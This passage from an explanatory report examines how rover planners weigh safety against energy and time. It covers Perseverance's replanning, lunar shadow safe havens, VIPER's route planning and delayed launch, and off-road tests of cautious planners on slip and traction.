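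Replanning also requires more testing, because engineers have to check many more possible outcomes than they would for a fixed list of commands. Work on Perseverance's system began in 2016, seven years before its first regular use. Parjan and Gaines report that testing for the first release covered 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies, and the most serious ones often concerned heating. JPL decided not to switch on some features that it had built. One would have let the rover extend an activity for as long as time and energy lasted, and another would have let it choose between a less demanding and a more demanding version of an activity. Waldram says that the benefits of these features did not justify the effort of testing and introducing them.

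The system has been dependable so far. Waldram counts 25 incident reports related to the new system among the mission's 159 since October 2023. Only six of the 25 involved failed activities. The team has returned to fixed sequences only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and during a software update.

This evidence is about time, heating and energy within a day's plan. It doesn't show whether a rover can take a riskier route because it is able to replan. Human planners choose Perseverance's general route, and a separate program called AutoNav steers it around obstacles. The Onboard Planner schedules the drive but doesn't choose the route or calculate a point of no return on soft ground.

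AutoNav's replanning shows why a vehicle that changes its path needs spare energy. In the summer of 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) gives the straight route as 520 m, including two stops to study rocks. The rover drove 759 m, or 46% farther, largely to avoid rocks that did not appear in the orbital images. The crossing still took only six sols of autonomous driving, and a JPL engineer estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more.

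Perseverance can pause and let its generator recharge the battery when a detour uses more energy than expected. A vehicle that relies on a single battery charge has to carry the extra energy from the start. If Route B in the example became 46% longer and used 46% more energy, it would need between 123 and 134 Wh. A vehicle that chose Route B for safety and carried 100 Wh would run out of energy before finishing it.

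## What does safety cost a solar rover in lunar shadow?

Near the Moon's south pole the Sun never rises far above the horizon, so hills and crater rims cast long shadows. Some crater floors, called permanently shadowed regions, never get sunlight, and they interest scientists because they may hold water ice. A solar rover that enters one runs on its battery until it returns to sunlight, and the sunlit patches keep moving. According to *An Overview of Mission Planning for the VIPER Rover* (Shirley and Balaban, 2022), the shadows move at about the average speed of VIPER, a rover NASA built to look for ice there.

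A delay can therefore strand a rover even on firm, well-mapped ground. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, simulate a rover that drives at 0.05 m/s. It draws 110 W while driving, 80 W while delayed by a fault, and 30 W in hibernation. Its panels generate about 615 W in full sun. Its battery holds 7,000 Wh, and the plan must keep 500 Wh in reserve.

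Suppose this rover finishes its work in a dark crater with 3,200 Wh of usable energy. A ridge 3.6 km away will be in full sun for 12 hours, starting 20 hours from now. The drive takes 20 hours and uses 2,200 Wh, so the rover arrives with 1,000 Wh just as the Sun reaches the ridge, and it can fill its battery in under ten hours. It could then survive nine days of darkness by hibernating.

If one fault stops the rover for ten hours on the way, it uses another 800 Wh and arrives with 200 Wh. Only two hours of sunlight are left, so it charges to about 1,370 Wh, enough for 46 hours of hibernation. If the next sunlight is more than 46 hours away, the rover is lost. The rover loses more than 4,000 Wh of charging by missing the sunlight, compared with the 800 Wh it uses while stopped.

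### Safe places and safe arrival times

A safe haven is a place with enough sunlight to sustain a parked rover for some period. Location alone doesn't determine whether the rover is safe. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2023) defines safety by the combination of the rover's location, arrival time and remaining charge.

For each haven, they set a minimum charge that the rover must have by a deadline. They then work backwards through hourly sunlight maps to find the least charge the rover could arrive with at each earlier time and still meet that requirement. A rover that arrives with more charge than this is safe.

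They also compute a recovery policy, which gives the action most likely to bring the rover to a safe state from any combination of place, time and charge. The rover can drive to one of the eight neighbouring cells on the map or wait. Safe states have a risk of 0 and failed states a risk of 1. The computation repeatedly updates the risk of every other state to the lowest average risk that any action gives over its possible outcomes, until the values stop changing.

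This resembles the method for consumption MDPs, which finds the least energy that guarantees reaching a charger. Lamarre and colleagues found it unclear how to apply that method here, because it assumes chargers always work, while a sunlit ridge can charge a rover only at certain hours. An absolute guarantee is also impossible in their model because faults occur at random, so there is always a small chance that enough will occur in a row to drain any battery.

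### The cost of rounding

A computer can store risks for only a limited number of times and charge levels, so it uses steps, such as one hour and 100 Wh, and rounds the rover's real state to one of them. This rounding can make the risk estimate too optimistic. Rounding the charge down is always cautious, because extra charge never increases the risk. Neither direction is always cautious for time, because arriving an hour later may be better or worse depending on where the Sun is.

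The 2023 method therefore tries both the earlier and the later time step and assumes the worse one, in effect adding a small worst-case rule to a probability calculation. Lamarre and colleagues compared it with two standard rounding methods, running a million simulated drives from each of 100 random starting states in the dark. The standard methods sometimes underestimated the risk, but the 2023 method never did.

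The caution builds up over a long drive. The study compared four rovers, each with a different speed but the same driving energy per metre, on a drive out of the area where NASA's LCROSS probe hit the Moon in 2009. The table gives the results for the earliest departure, from 100,000 simulated drives at each speed.

| Rover speed | Predicted risk of loss | Losses in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | 9.8% | 2.1% |
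| 0.03 m/s | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 m/s | 7.0% | 0.0% |

A 5% risk limit would have prevented the fastest rover from leaving, although that rover hardly ever failed. Lamarre and colleagues explain that fast rovers could take longer trips to collect more sunlight, and these trips involved more steps and therefore more rounding. Smaller steps reduce the problem but take more computing.

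Faster rovers were safer. With predicted risk limited to 10%, the slowest rover could leave 15 hours after the earliest departure but not 44 hours after it, while the fastest could leave 82 hours after it. Driving a metre took the same energy at every speed, so the fast rover's advantage was having more time to recover from a fault and still reach sunlight.

### A planner with a risk limit

The 2023 policy only gets the rover to safety. The 2024 planner also sends it to places of scientific interest, called waypoints, in a fixed order. The planner tracks the rover's position, the time, the battery charge and the next waypoint, and looks for a plan that reaches as many waypoints as possible while keeping the risk of loss below a chosen limit.

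Faults occur on average once every 5 km of driving, and each one stops the rover for ten hours. The delay could represent the time engineers on Earth need to fix a problem. The chance of driving d metres without a fault is e^(−d/5000), which is 95.3% for one 240 m map cell.

To search every possible sequence of faults would take far too long. The planner instead follows a single fault-free route and assumes that after any fault the rover switches to the recovery policy, whose risk it has already calculated. The risk at each point of the route is then roughly:

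chance of no fault × risk at the next point + chance of a fault × risk after a ten-hour delay

Suppose the rover has a 1% risk of loss if it reaches the next point on time, but a 4.7% chance of a ten-hour delay on the way, which would raise that risk to 30%. The overall risk is 0.953 × 1% + 0.047 × 30%, or about 2.4%. A planner with a 2% limit rejects this step, even though the risk without a delay is below the limit.

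The search runs backwards from the last waypoint, so the planner has already computed the risk at later points and can drop a dangerous step as soon as it finds one. If it can't connect the rover's starting point to all the waypoints, it removes the last waypoint and searches again.

When a fault occurs, the planner searches again from the rover's new state. If it finds another plan within the limit, the rover continues its science. Otherwise, the rover follows the recovery policy to a safe haven. The limit applies to each plan separately, so a rover that has survived one fault may take on up to 2% of new risk, and the risk over the whole mission could in principle exceed 2%.

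### The simulated trip in Cabeus Crater

Lamarre and colleagues tested the planner on maps of Cabeus Crater, near the south pole, with five waypoints and 82 hours to reach safety. Two waypoints stayed dark throughout. The scientific work alone needed 9,500 Wh, more than the battery could hold, so the rover had to recharge on the way.

They first planned the trip with TEMPEST, an older planner that ignores faults, and then with the same planner under a 2% risk limit. They also compared the risk-limited planner with a slower method that finds the best policy its time and energy steps allow.

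| | Ignores faults | 2% limit | Slower method, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned duration without faults | 53.4 h | 55.9 h | not reported |
| Highest predicted risk along the plan | 23% | 1.7% | not reported |
| Losses in 10,000 simulated trips | not run | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Average score | not run | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Time to compute the first plan | not reported | 31 minutes | 2 hours |

The safer route was about half a kilometre longer, which at the rover's speed accounts for nearly all of the extra 2.5 hours. On that route, the rover stayed in sunlight slightly longer and kept closer to safety at the dangerous times. The plan that ignored faults was most dangerous near the first waypoint, where the battery ran very low far from both sunlight and a safe haven.

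Cutting the highest risk from 23% to 1.7% is worth an increase of about 5% in planned time. The 23% is probably too high, though, because it is a prediction from the recovery policy, which is designed to overstate risk. In the two-route example, removing a 20% risk of stranding raised average energy use by 16%.

The study does not measure how much science the rover gives up for safety. Without faults, both plans visit all five waypoints. In the simulated trips, the planner with the limit averaged a score of 2.77. Each waypoint adds 1 to the score and every other action subtracts 0.001, so the rover visited a little under three waypoints on average. It missed some waypoints because faults used up the time and others because the planner had it retreat. Lamarre and colleagues did not run the planner that ignores faults through the same trips, so the study does not show how many more waypoints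 it would have reached or how often it would have lost the rover.

The slower method lost about half as many rovers as the faster planner, 0.8% compared with 1.5%, and scored just as well. The extra safety took more computing time but apparently didn't reduce the science done. The slower method has to solve for every combination of place, time, charge and number of waypoints visited, which comes to almost seven million states. The faster planner needs the full calculation only for its recovery policy, which has about 1.2 million states.

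Lamarre and colleagues also simulated a longer drive near the LCROSS impact site with a 30,000 Wh battery and a 5% risk limit. The rover then had to survive the two-week lunar night, which takes about 10,000 Wh at 30 W. They describe three trips. In two, the rover suffered six faults and still visited both waypoints, but it reached safety in only one of them. A 5% limit permits such losses, and three selected trips do not show how often they happen.

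### Delays instead of soft soil

In both studies, the timing of faults is uncertain but the terrain is known. The rover drives at constant speed and power, so the energy for a step depends only on its length. The planner avoids slopes above 20 degrees. Lamarre and colleagues write that they could easily add slip to the model, but a known amount of slip would still not account for uncertainty about the soil.

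Soft soil could do more harm than a fault. If the wheels had a slip ratio of 0.42 for the whole 3.6 km drive to the ridge, as a test wheel did in loose sand, the drive would take about 34 hours instead of 20, and the rover would miss all 12 hours of sunlight. Even if it still drew only 110 W, its 3,200 Wh would run out after 29 hours, before it arrived.

The model also treats faults on different stretches as independent, so it could understate the risk if one type of soil delayed the rover all along the route. Lamarre and colleagues take the assumption of a constant average fault rate from earlier mission studies, some of which used records from Mars, and they acknowledge that the exact rate and the length of the delays are difficult to predict. A wrong rate can have a large effect on the estimated risk. If the rover never waits on the 53.4-hour plan, it drives about 7.6 km, and the 82-hour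 limit leaves room for two ten-hour faults but not three. The chance of three or more faults is about 20% at an average of one per 5 km and nearly 60% at one per 2.5 km.

### How VIPER's planners choose safe havens

VIPER, the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover, weighs about 450 kg and runs on solar power. People on Earth drive it over a direct radio link, which is lost for about half of each month while the Earth is below the Moon's horizon. NASA plans its routes in two-week stretches, each of which must end at a safe haven before the link is lost.

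VIPER can survive 50 hours of darkness in hibernation. Shirley and Balaban calculated the sunlight and the view of Earth over six months at points 20 m apart across about 3,000 square miles around the pole. They counted a point as a safe haven if it was never dark for more than 50 hours while Earth was out of sight.

This rule strongly influenced where the rover would go. The Nobile area offered 45 working days, compared with 20 for the next best area and five for Cabeus, and had the longest and most varied routes. Lamarre and colleagues criticise relying on hours of darkness alone. They argue that this rules out many interesting regions and does not protect a rover that reaches a haven with a low battery just as a dark period begins. To fix both problems, they need a charge requirement for each arrival time, and their simulated rovers carry large batteries.

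Working in the dark uses energy much faster than hibernating. Balaban, Booth and colleagues (2025) say in *SHERPA* that VIPER can operate for roughly ten hours in shadow. Its average speed, including time spent waiting for commands, is about 1 cm/s, so it would cover about 360 m in that time. It could go about 180 m into a shadowed region and come back, or less if it stopped to drill.

### Testing plans instead of padding them

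Curiosity's operators scheduled extra time for each activity. VIPER's main planning software, SHERPA, relies less on margins fixed in advance. It first looks for a plan with a high scientific return, then finds the points where the mission is most at risk and adds contingency branches there. Planners then test the plan in many simulated missions in which the rover's speed, power use and activity times vary and the radio link sometimes drops out.

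The simulations also include a late landing, a different starting charge and bursts of radiation from the Sun (Ennico-Smith, Colaprete and colleagues, 2023, *VIPER Mission Traverse Planning*). Most of these problems show up as delays, and one delay can cause others, because later parts of the route depend on narrow windows of sunlight and radio contact. The team plans to update the whole route about once a month, while the rover hibernates, or whenever the rover has to take a contingency branch.

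The same simulations helped engineers decide how much hardware margin to carry. They considered removing one of the rover's three solar panels to save weight. Balaban and colleagues compared simulated missions with two and three panels, and the project kept all three. The researchers also studied driving towards the Sun, where glare in the camera images slows the rover by forcing it to zigzag.

Balaban and colleagues do not report how often the simulated missions failed or how much the safer plans reduced the science return. They describe a method in use, but they can't yet show how well it works because VIPER has not flown.

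### VIPER's delayed launch

NASA announced in July 2024 that it would cancel VIPER. *For parts* (Dreier, 2024) reports that the rover was complete and starting its final tests at the time. But in September 2025, NASA gave Blue Origin a conditional contract to deliver the rover. NASA says the planned 100-day mission requires a landing by late 2027.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* reported in May 2026 that VIPER would fly on Blue Origin's second Mark 1 lander, which depends on the first. Space Odyssey Hub's *Blue Moon MK1 / VIPER Delivery* described the first flight as delayed indefinitely in mid-2026, after a rocket failure in April and a launch pad explosion in May. In October, NASA (2026) still listed VIPER among the topics of an update on its Moon rovers.

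Griffin, the lander originally meant to carry VIPER, now carries a commercial rover instead. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) lists a late 2026 launch for the lander, bound for Nobile Crater, the area VIPER's planners had picked.

A late launch affects VIPER's route because a different landing date changes where shadows fall. The mission also has to fit into the polar spring and summer, when the area gets enough sunlight. SHERPA has already produced plans for many possible start dates.

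### Removing the need for sunlight

NASA is also considering a rover that would not need sunlight. The proposal, called PROMISE, would send a test version of the Mars rovers that is now at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to the lunar south pole. Engadget's *One of NASA's Mars rovers could find itself promised to the moon* reports that the rover would carry a radioisotope generator, and quotes a NASA official saying it could "go anywhere we want, regardless of the illumination".

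The plans are not final. NASA's administrator said the agency is still defining the mission, according to GeekWire, and HotHardware's *Nuclear Mars Rover Will Conquer Deadly Nights At NASA Moon Base* reports that NASA has not confirmed the generator. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) still included the rover among NASA's plans in November.

A nuclear generator would make delays less harmful. When the simulated solar rover stops for ten hours in the dark, it loses 800 Wh and may miss its next chance to charge. A nuclear rover that sleeps during the delay gains energy, as Perseverance does on Mars. It would still have limited power and need to rest between drives, but it would not have to reach sunlight in time to recharge.

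This protection is expensive. The Planetary Society's *The Cost of a PROMISE* estimates that the mission would cost between $700 million and $1.3 billion and would not launch until the early 2030s, partly because NASA would have to prove that parts possibly 17 or more years old can survive spaceflight. The estimate covers a whole mission, so it can't be compared directly with an extra 2.5 hours of driving. A nuclear rover might also be able to explore deep inside a region that a solar rover could never leave in time, even with the extra driving.

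A generator would not restore radio contact when the Earth is below the horizon, so the rover would need a relay satellite or more autonomy to work through those weeks. The generator would not help much on soft ground either. Curiosity has a generator of this kind and still failed to cross the ripples in Hidden Valley.

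## Does planning for bad ground pay off in off-road tests?

Researchers have compared planners on rough ground mostly in simulation, with a few short tests on real vehicles. Planners that allow for bad ground usually reach the goal more often than those that plan for average conditions. They sometimes save time too, but their safer routes can take more energy.

### Maximising the chance of staying within the budget

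*High-Confidence Trajectory Planning for Off-Road Automated Vehicles under Energy Constraints* (2023) describes a planner that chooses the path most likely to stay within the vehicle's energy limit, instead of the path with the lowest expected energy use. It estimates the energy for each stage of a path by sampling and approximates the uncertainty with a bell curve, so that standard methods can solve the problem as one without randomness. A separate controller drives the vehicle using a model of the vehicle on soft ground. In Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a trip many times under random conditions, this method outperformed planning for minimum expected energy.

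If a route's total energy use follows a bell curve, the route most likely to stay within budget is the one with the highest value of

(usable energy − mean energy) / σ

The table applies this rule to the two-route example, where σ is 32 Wh for Route A and 2.3 Wh for Route B.

| Usable energy | Route A, bell-curve estimate | Route A, true chance | Route B, bell-curve estimate | Route B, true chance |
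|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Wh | 67% | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| 100 Wh | 77% | 80% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 150 Wh | 99% | 100% | almost 100% | 100% |

Like minimax, the rule always picks Route B, so it wastes energy when 150 Wh is available and picks the less reliable route when 90 Wh is available. Both errors arise because Route A's energy use has only two possible values, which the bell curve fits badly. A 2% chance constraint would avoid the waste at 150 Wh if the planner then chose the allowed route with the lowest mean energy use.

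Planning for reliability alone can produce high-cost plans. Kwak, Pivtoraiko and Simmons (2008), in *Combining Cost and Reliability for Rough Terrain Navigation*, started with a rover planner that already allowed for uncertain sensing and motion but was poor at keeping costs down. Adding energy use as an explicit cost produced lower-cost plans in simulation.

### Climbing out of a crater

In *Robust Path Planning for Slope Traversing Under Uncertainty in Slip Prediction* (2020), Inotsume, Kubota and Wettergreen simulated a 25 kg lunar rover prototype from Carnegie Mellon University. The rover had to drive from the floor of a crater to the flat ground outside, up inner walls with slopes of 15° to 28°.

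All the planners in the comparison minimised expected energy and differed only in how they limited slip. The first rejected any stretch where the mean predicted slip was above 0.8. At a slip of 0.8, the wheels turn through five metres for every metre of progress. The second used a chance constraint, which required at least a 95% probability that slip would stay below 0.8 along the whole path. The third limited mean slip to 0.5.

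Inotsume and colleagues generated 100 paths with each planner, because the search samples points at random and gives a different path each time. They then simulated 500 drives along each path with random errors in slip and power.

| Slip rule | Drives that stayed below the slip limit | Drives that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slip below 0.8 | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| 95% chance of staying below 0.8 | 97.6% | 100% |
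| Mean slip below 0.5 | 3.8% | 100% |

The first planner headed almost straight up the wall, and about one drive in ten got stuck. A limit on mean slip has the same weakness as a budget equal to the mean energy. If mean slip is right at the limit on three stretches and the errors are independent, only one drive in eight would stay below the limit throughout.

The chance-constrained planner took longer, diagonal routes up the wall. In this test, these routes succeeded more often than the direct ones but used more energy.

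The stricter limit on mean slip worked just as well at getting the rover out. Drives planned with it nearly always exceeded a slip of 0.5, but none got stuck. Rover operators already use fixed margins like this, and the result suggests that a generous one can be enough. The chance constraint lets operators choose the level of risk directly, whereas the limit of 0.5 has no stated probability.

Too much caution could leave the planner without a route. Inotsume and colleagues varied the required probability and the slip limit on a second simulated terrain, a plateau with a 25° slope. Raising the required probability from 50% to 99% produced longer, shallower climbs that used more energy. With an 80% probability and a slip limit of 0.4, the planner found a path in only 34 of 100 attempts. A suitable route therefore existed, but the search stopped before finding one in the other 66. They suggest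 starting with strict settings and relaxing them if the planner finds no path.

Inotsume and colleagues assumed the size of the slip errors in these simulations. They made the errors grow with the slope and vary independently from place to place, though they acknowledge that slip at nearby points on natural ground is probably related.

### Predicted slip on mixed soils

Endo, Taniai and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers*, tested cautious planning on terrain with several soil types. Their planner estimates from images how likely each soil type is at each point, then combines these estimates with a model of how slip varies with slope on each type to get a probability distribution over slip. It then finds the quickest route using either the expected slip or a more pessimistic value. The most cautious version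 uses CVaR, the average slip over the worst 1% of outcomes.

The tests used three sets of 100 generated maps. In the first, standard set, colour identified the soil and slip was fairly predictable. The second set had much noisier slip, especially on slopes. The third set also had noisy slip, and pairs of soils with different slip shared the same colour. The simulated rover had to cross about 113 m at a commanded speed of 0.1 m/s. A crossing failed if slip reached 1 or if the rover lost control going downhill.

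| Maps | Slip value used | Maps with a route | Successful crossings | Average time | Average highest slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Expected | 100 | 75 | 22.5 min | 56% |
| Standard | CVaR | 100 | 96 | 23.2 min | 46% |
| Noisy slip | Expected | 100 | 71 | 23.1 min | 68% |
| Noisy slip | CVaR | 90 | 77 | 27.2 min | 61% |
| Shared colours | Expected | 100 | 38 | 24.0 min | 81% |
| Shared colours | CVaR | 96 | 95 | 26.4 min | 64% |

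On the standard maps, cautious planning prevented most of the failures and added only 3% to the average time. It helped most where soils shared a colour. There, planning for the expected slip understated the risk that a patch was the slippery soil, while planning for the worst 1% of outcomes took that risk into account.

The cautious planner worked less well on the maps with noisy slip. It found no route on 10 maps, and successful crossings rose only from 71 to 77. Failed crossings fell from 29 to 13, which matters greatly if a failure means losing the rover. The planner's average time was 18% higher, but the standard deviation was 37 minutes, more than the average, so a few very slow crossings probably account for much of the increase. A less extreme rule, which used the slip value exceeded only 1% of the time, found routes on 98 of these maps and also completed 77 crossings, but 21 failed.

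Caution made things worse in one test. Endo and colleagues also tried an older method that considers only the most likely soil type at each point. On the maps where soil types shared colours, it completed 11 crossings with expected slip but only two with CVaR, which did not help when the method had picked the wrong soil.

### How a cautious route can be faster

Endo and colleagues averaged the time over successful crossings only, so a rover that got stuck did not raise its planner's average. When a test counts every trip, cautious planning can also give a shorter average time. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, simulated a robot on a grid of dirt and vegetation, where vegetation could slow it down badly. Over 1,000 trials, planning on mean speed gave the longest average time and the most variable times. Planning only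 on the worst 10% of speeds gave consistent but slow trips, because the robot avoided most of the vegetation. A planner that used the midpoint between the two speeds had the shortest average time.

Suppose a 10 m shortcut runs through bushes, and the robot drives through at 1 m/s with probability 0.8 and at 0.1 m/s with probability 0.2. Its mean speed is 0.82 m/s, so a planner that uses mean speed estimates that the shortcut takes about 12 s. The actual mean time is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 s, because each slow trip takes 100 s.

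| Planning rule | Estimated time for the shortcut | Choice if the detour takes 20 s | Choice if the detour takes 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 12 s | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Worst 10% of speeds | 100 s | Detour | Detour |
| Midpoint of the two speeds | 22 s | Detour | Shortcut |
| Mean time | 28 s | Detour | Shortcut |

The planner that uses mean speed loses 8 s on average when the detour is short, and the most cautious planner loses 12 s when the detour is long. The midpoint happens to give the right answer in both cases, but so does using the mean time, which involves no caution.

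The planner in the grid test averaged speed instead of time, which weakens the claim that caution beats planning for the average. Mean speed doesn't give the mean time, just as putting the mean slip into the driving formula underestimates mean energy. If the probabilities are right, no other fixed route can be faster on average than the one with the lowest true mean time, and the same holds for energy. A cautious planner can still reduce the chance of a very bad trip, but it can save time or energy on average only if the other planner miscalculated its average or had poor estimates of the ground.

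In a more realistic simulation, Cai and colleagues had a wheeled robot drive up to 35 m through grass and bushes. About a quarter of the bushes were impassable, but the robot's map labelled both grass and bushes as vegetation. When the robot planned with mean speed, it reached its goal within 40 s in 42% of trials. Giving the worst speeds a weight of 0.6 and the mean a weight of 0.4 raised this to 72%. The robot's average speed on successful trials fell moderately because it stayed on dirt more.

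### Planning for poor traction on real vehicles

Cai and colleagues later replaced speed with traction, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. Traction equals 1 minus slip when the robot moves more slowly than commanded. *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (Cai, Everett and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to predict how likely each traction value is on each kind of ground. The planner then predicts the robot's motion using the average of the worst fraction α of traction values.

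The simulations covered 40 random maps, with five random draws of traction on each, for a total of 200 runs per setting. When α was low enough, at 20%, planning on poor traction did at least about as well as a second cautious method, which computes the CVaR of the travel time itself. That second method succeeded more often and was faster than planning on mean traction. But in the densest vegetation, making the second method more cautious eventually lowered its success rate and slowed it down.

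Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) explain in *EVORA* one reason why planning for very poor traction can trap a robot. In their simulations, the planner predicts motion only 10 s ahead. At a top speed of 3 m/s, its predictions reach up to 30 m if it assumes perfect traction, but only 6 m if it assumes a traction of 0.2. With the shorter range, it may find no way round an obstacle, and the robot may stop making progress.

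A simpler rule that put a large penalty on driving through vegetation had the highest success rate in the dense vegetation. With this rule, the robot always went round the vegetation, which took longer. The rule is close to treating all vegetation as impassable, and it works only if there is a way round.

EVORA also includes tests on two real robots. Indoors, a small radio-controlled car drove laps of a track where it could take a shortcut through artificial vegetation or a longer, clear route. Each planner ran five races of two laps. Planning on the average of the worst 80% of traction values gave the best time and a 100% success rate. Planning on mean traction led to slower races and more collisions.

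The cautious car was faster partly because it steered better. When the planner assumed mean traction, it expected the car to turn more sharply than it did, so the car always turned too late for the shortcut. Assuming lower traction made the car take a wider turn and enter the shortcut cleanly. Caution here helped the car use the riskier ground, whereas in the simulations it mostly kept the robots off such ground. With the method that computes the CVaR of travel time, the car consistently took the detour, and at cautious settings it sometimes stopped near obstacles.

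The outdoor test used Spot, a four-legged robot, in tall grass and bushes. Each planner made three round trips. The fastest planner used the worst 90% of traction values, a very mild form of caution. The planner that penalised vegetation heavily did badly this time because vegetation covered most of the area. With that planner, the robot got stuck and people had to intervene.

These results provide limited evidence for mild caution on real robots. More caution made the car slower. Five races or six one-way trips per setting can reveal only large differences. Cai and colleagues also chose the best setting from the same runs that measured its performance, which tends to overstate that performance.

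### Separating better averages from caution

A newer comparison helps separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of calculating the average properly. In *ProTrav*, Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a robot that scans the ground with a laser. The scans leave gaps, for example where the ground drops out of sight. Planners often fill these gaps with the average of the possible surfaces, which may look flat and safe even if some of those surfaces include a steep drop.

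ProTrav instead generates many possible surfaces that fit the scan and calculates a cost for each from its slope, roughness and step height. It then plans on the mean cost plus κ standard deviations, so κ = 0 means planning on the true average cost. Zuo and colleagues tested these rules in simulation with the same short-range controller, running each route 10 times. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

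| Planning rule | Mountain, four routes | Cliff, first route | Cliff, second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the average surface | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Average cost (κ = 0) | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| κ = 0.84 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| κ = 1.645 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

On the first cliff route, calculating the average correctly gave most of the improvement, and the difference between 80% and 90% is one run. On the second route, the correct average did not help. The robot fell in all ten runs with κ = 0 and in only one with κ = 1.645. Caution made no difference to success on the mountain, where the robot could see the ground well and the standard deviations were small.

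The main danger here was a fall, which has little to do with energy use. Zuo and colleagues also drove a real robot with the cautious planner but did not run another planner for comparison. In one extra trial, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil, and the planner routed it up the mound. The supervisor stopped the robot because the planner assesses the shape of the ground and cannot detect loose soil.

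Measuring the soil directly can show a planner where caution is needed. In the field test for *Scout-Rover cooperation*, a legged robot mapped the strength of the sand in a 10 m by 15 m area at White Sands, New Mexico. An operator then drove a wheeled rover by remote control along two paths. On the straight path, the rover reached the first target but got stuck before the second. On a path that avoided the weak sand, it reached both. The straight path did not take terrain into account, so the test shows the value of a soil map but does not compare a cautious planner with one that uses averages. It also covers only one drive on each path and leaves out the resources needed to send the scout first.

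### From time and slip to energy

Of the tests on uncertain ground, the CMU slope study gives the clearest comparison of energy use, and its cautious paths used more energy. The 2023 high-confidence planner is the closest match to an energy-limited vehicle because it plans against a limit on energy. Endo and colleagues measured time and slip, Cai and colleagues measured time, speed and success, and Zuo and colleagues recorded success and how far the robot tilted.

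Time is a reasonable guide to energy when a vehicle's power draw is steady. If the rover in Endo and colleagues' simulation drew a constant 110 W, the average successful crossing on the maps with noisy slip would use about 42 Wh when planned with expected slip and 50 Wh when planned with CVaR. Time can be misleading on hilly ground. The 10 kg robot uses 2.1 times as much driving energy per metre on a firm 10° climb as on level ground, so a level detour 1.5 times as long would take more time but less driving energy.

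The slip and traction tests also do not model a limited battery, so a long detour counts as a success however much energy it takes. With 45 Wh of usable energy, the rover drawing 110 W could drive for about 24.5 minutes. On the maps with noisy slip, the average successful crossing took 23.1 minutes when planned with expected slip and 27.2 minutes when planned cautiously, so the battery would last for the first but not the second.

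## What happens when the terrain estimates are wrong?

Suppose the ground on Route A is soft 40% of the time, but the planner's estimate is 20%. Route B runs over known ground, so the error does not affect it. The table compares the planner's estimates with the true figures for a vehicle with 100 Wh of usable energy.

| Plan | Average energy, estimated | Average energy, true | Chance of stranding, estimated | Chance of stranding, true |
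|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 76 Wh | 92 Wh | 20% | 40% |
| Route B | 88 Wh | 88 Wh | 0% | 0% |
| Start on Route A, turn back after 3 Wh if soft | 66.8 Wh | 73.6 Wh | 0% | 0% |

Over five independent trips on Route A, the chance of at least one stranding rises from 67% to 92%. Route A also loses its advantage in average energy, because it uses more than Route B once the chance of soft ground passes 35%. The plan that turns back stays safe because its safety depends on recognising soft ground early and on the most energy a trip can need, and neither changes with how often the ground is soft.

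### Variation and ignorance

A planner's terrain estimates can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the ground itself, such as sand that differs from metre to metre, and it remains however much data the planner has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having little or no data on a soil, and it shrinks as the planner collects more.

If a vehicle has encountered soft ground on 2 of 10 trips, its planner would estimate the chance at 20%. If the true chance were 40%, the vehicle would still encounter soft ground on two or fewer of 10 trips 17% of the time, so ten trips cannot rule that out. Over 100 trips, with the same true chance, the probability of encountering it on 20 or fewer would be below one in 10,000. The planner would then have a good estimate of the frequency, but it still could not predict whether the next trip would involve soft ground.

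Planners usually protect against variation in terrain with a margin, but when they don't know enough about the terrain, they need to collect more data or avoid it. A learned predictor can make these cases hard to tell apart, because it produces a precise number even for soil unlike anything in its training data. EVORA, one of the planners in the off-road driving tests, estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately and steers robots away from unfamiliar ground.

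### How accurate are energy predictions?

Two field studies measured how prediction errors grow on unfamiliar ground. Both trained a neural network to predict the energy a wheeled robot needs per metre. *Predicting Energy Consumption of Ground Robots On Uneven Terrains* trained its network on a third of one grass field. Eder and Steinbauer-Wagner trained theirs on grass, mud, and paved and unpaved roads.

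| Training data | Test ground | Average error per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Grass only | Rest of the same field | 9.1% |
| Grass only | Another grass site, about 2 km away | 12.9% |
| Grass only | Dirt playground | 19.6% |
| Four ground types | Same area, all types | 10.8% |
| Four ground types | Nearby new area, all types | 12.8% |
| Four ground types | Same area, mud | 10.6% |
| Four ground types | Nearby new area, mud | 22.5% |

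Independent errors averaging 12% per metre would shrink to about 1% of the total over 100 m, but an error shared by every metre does not cancel. On the dirt playground, shifting all the predictions to match the true average cut the error from 19.6% to 12.6%, which means much of the error was shared. This mistake was on the safe side, because the dirt was smoother than the grass and took less energy than predicted. A network trained on the dirt and used on the grass would presumably have underestimated the energy needed.

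Route B is also vulnerable to this kind of error. The planner estimates that it needs at most 92 Wh, so a 100 Wh battery is enough only if the true maximum is no more than 8.7% higher.

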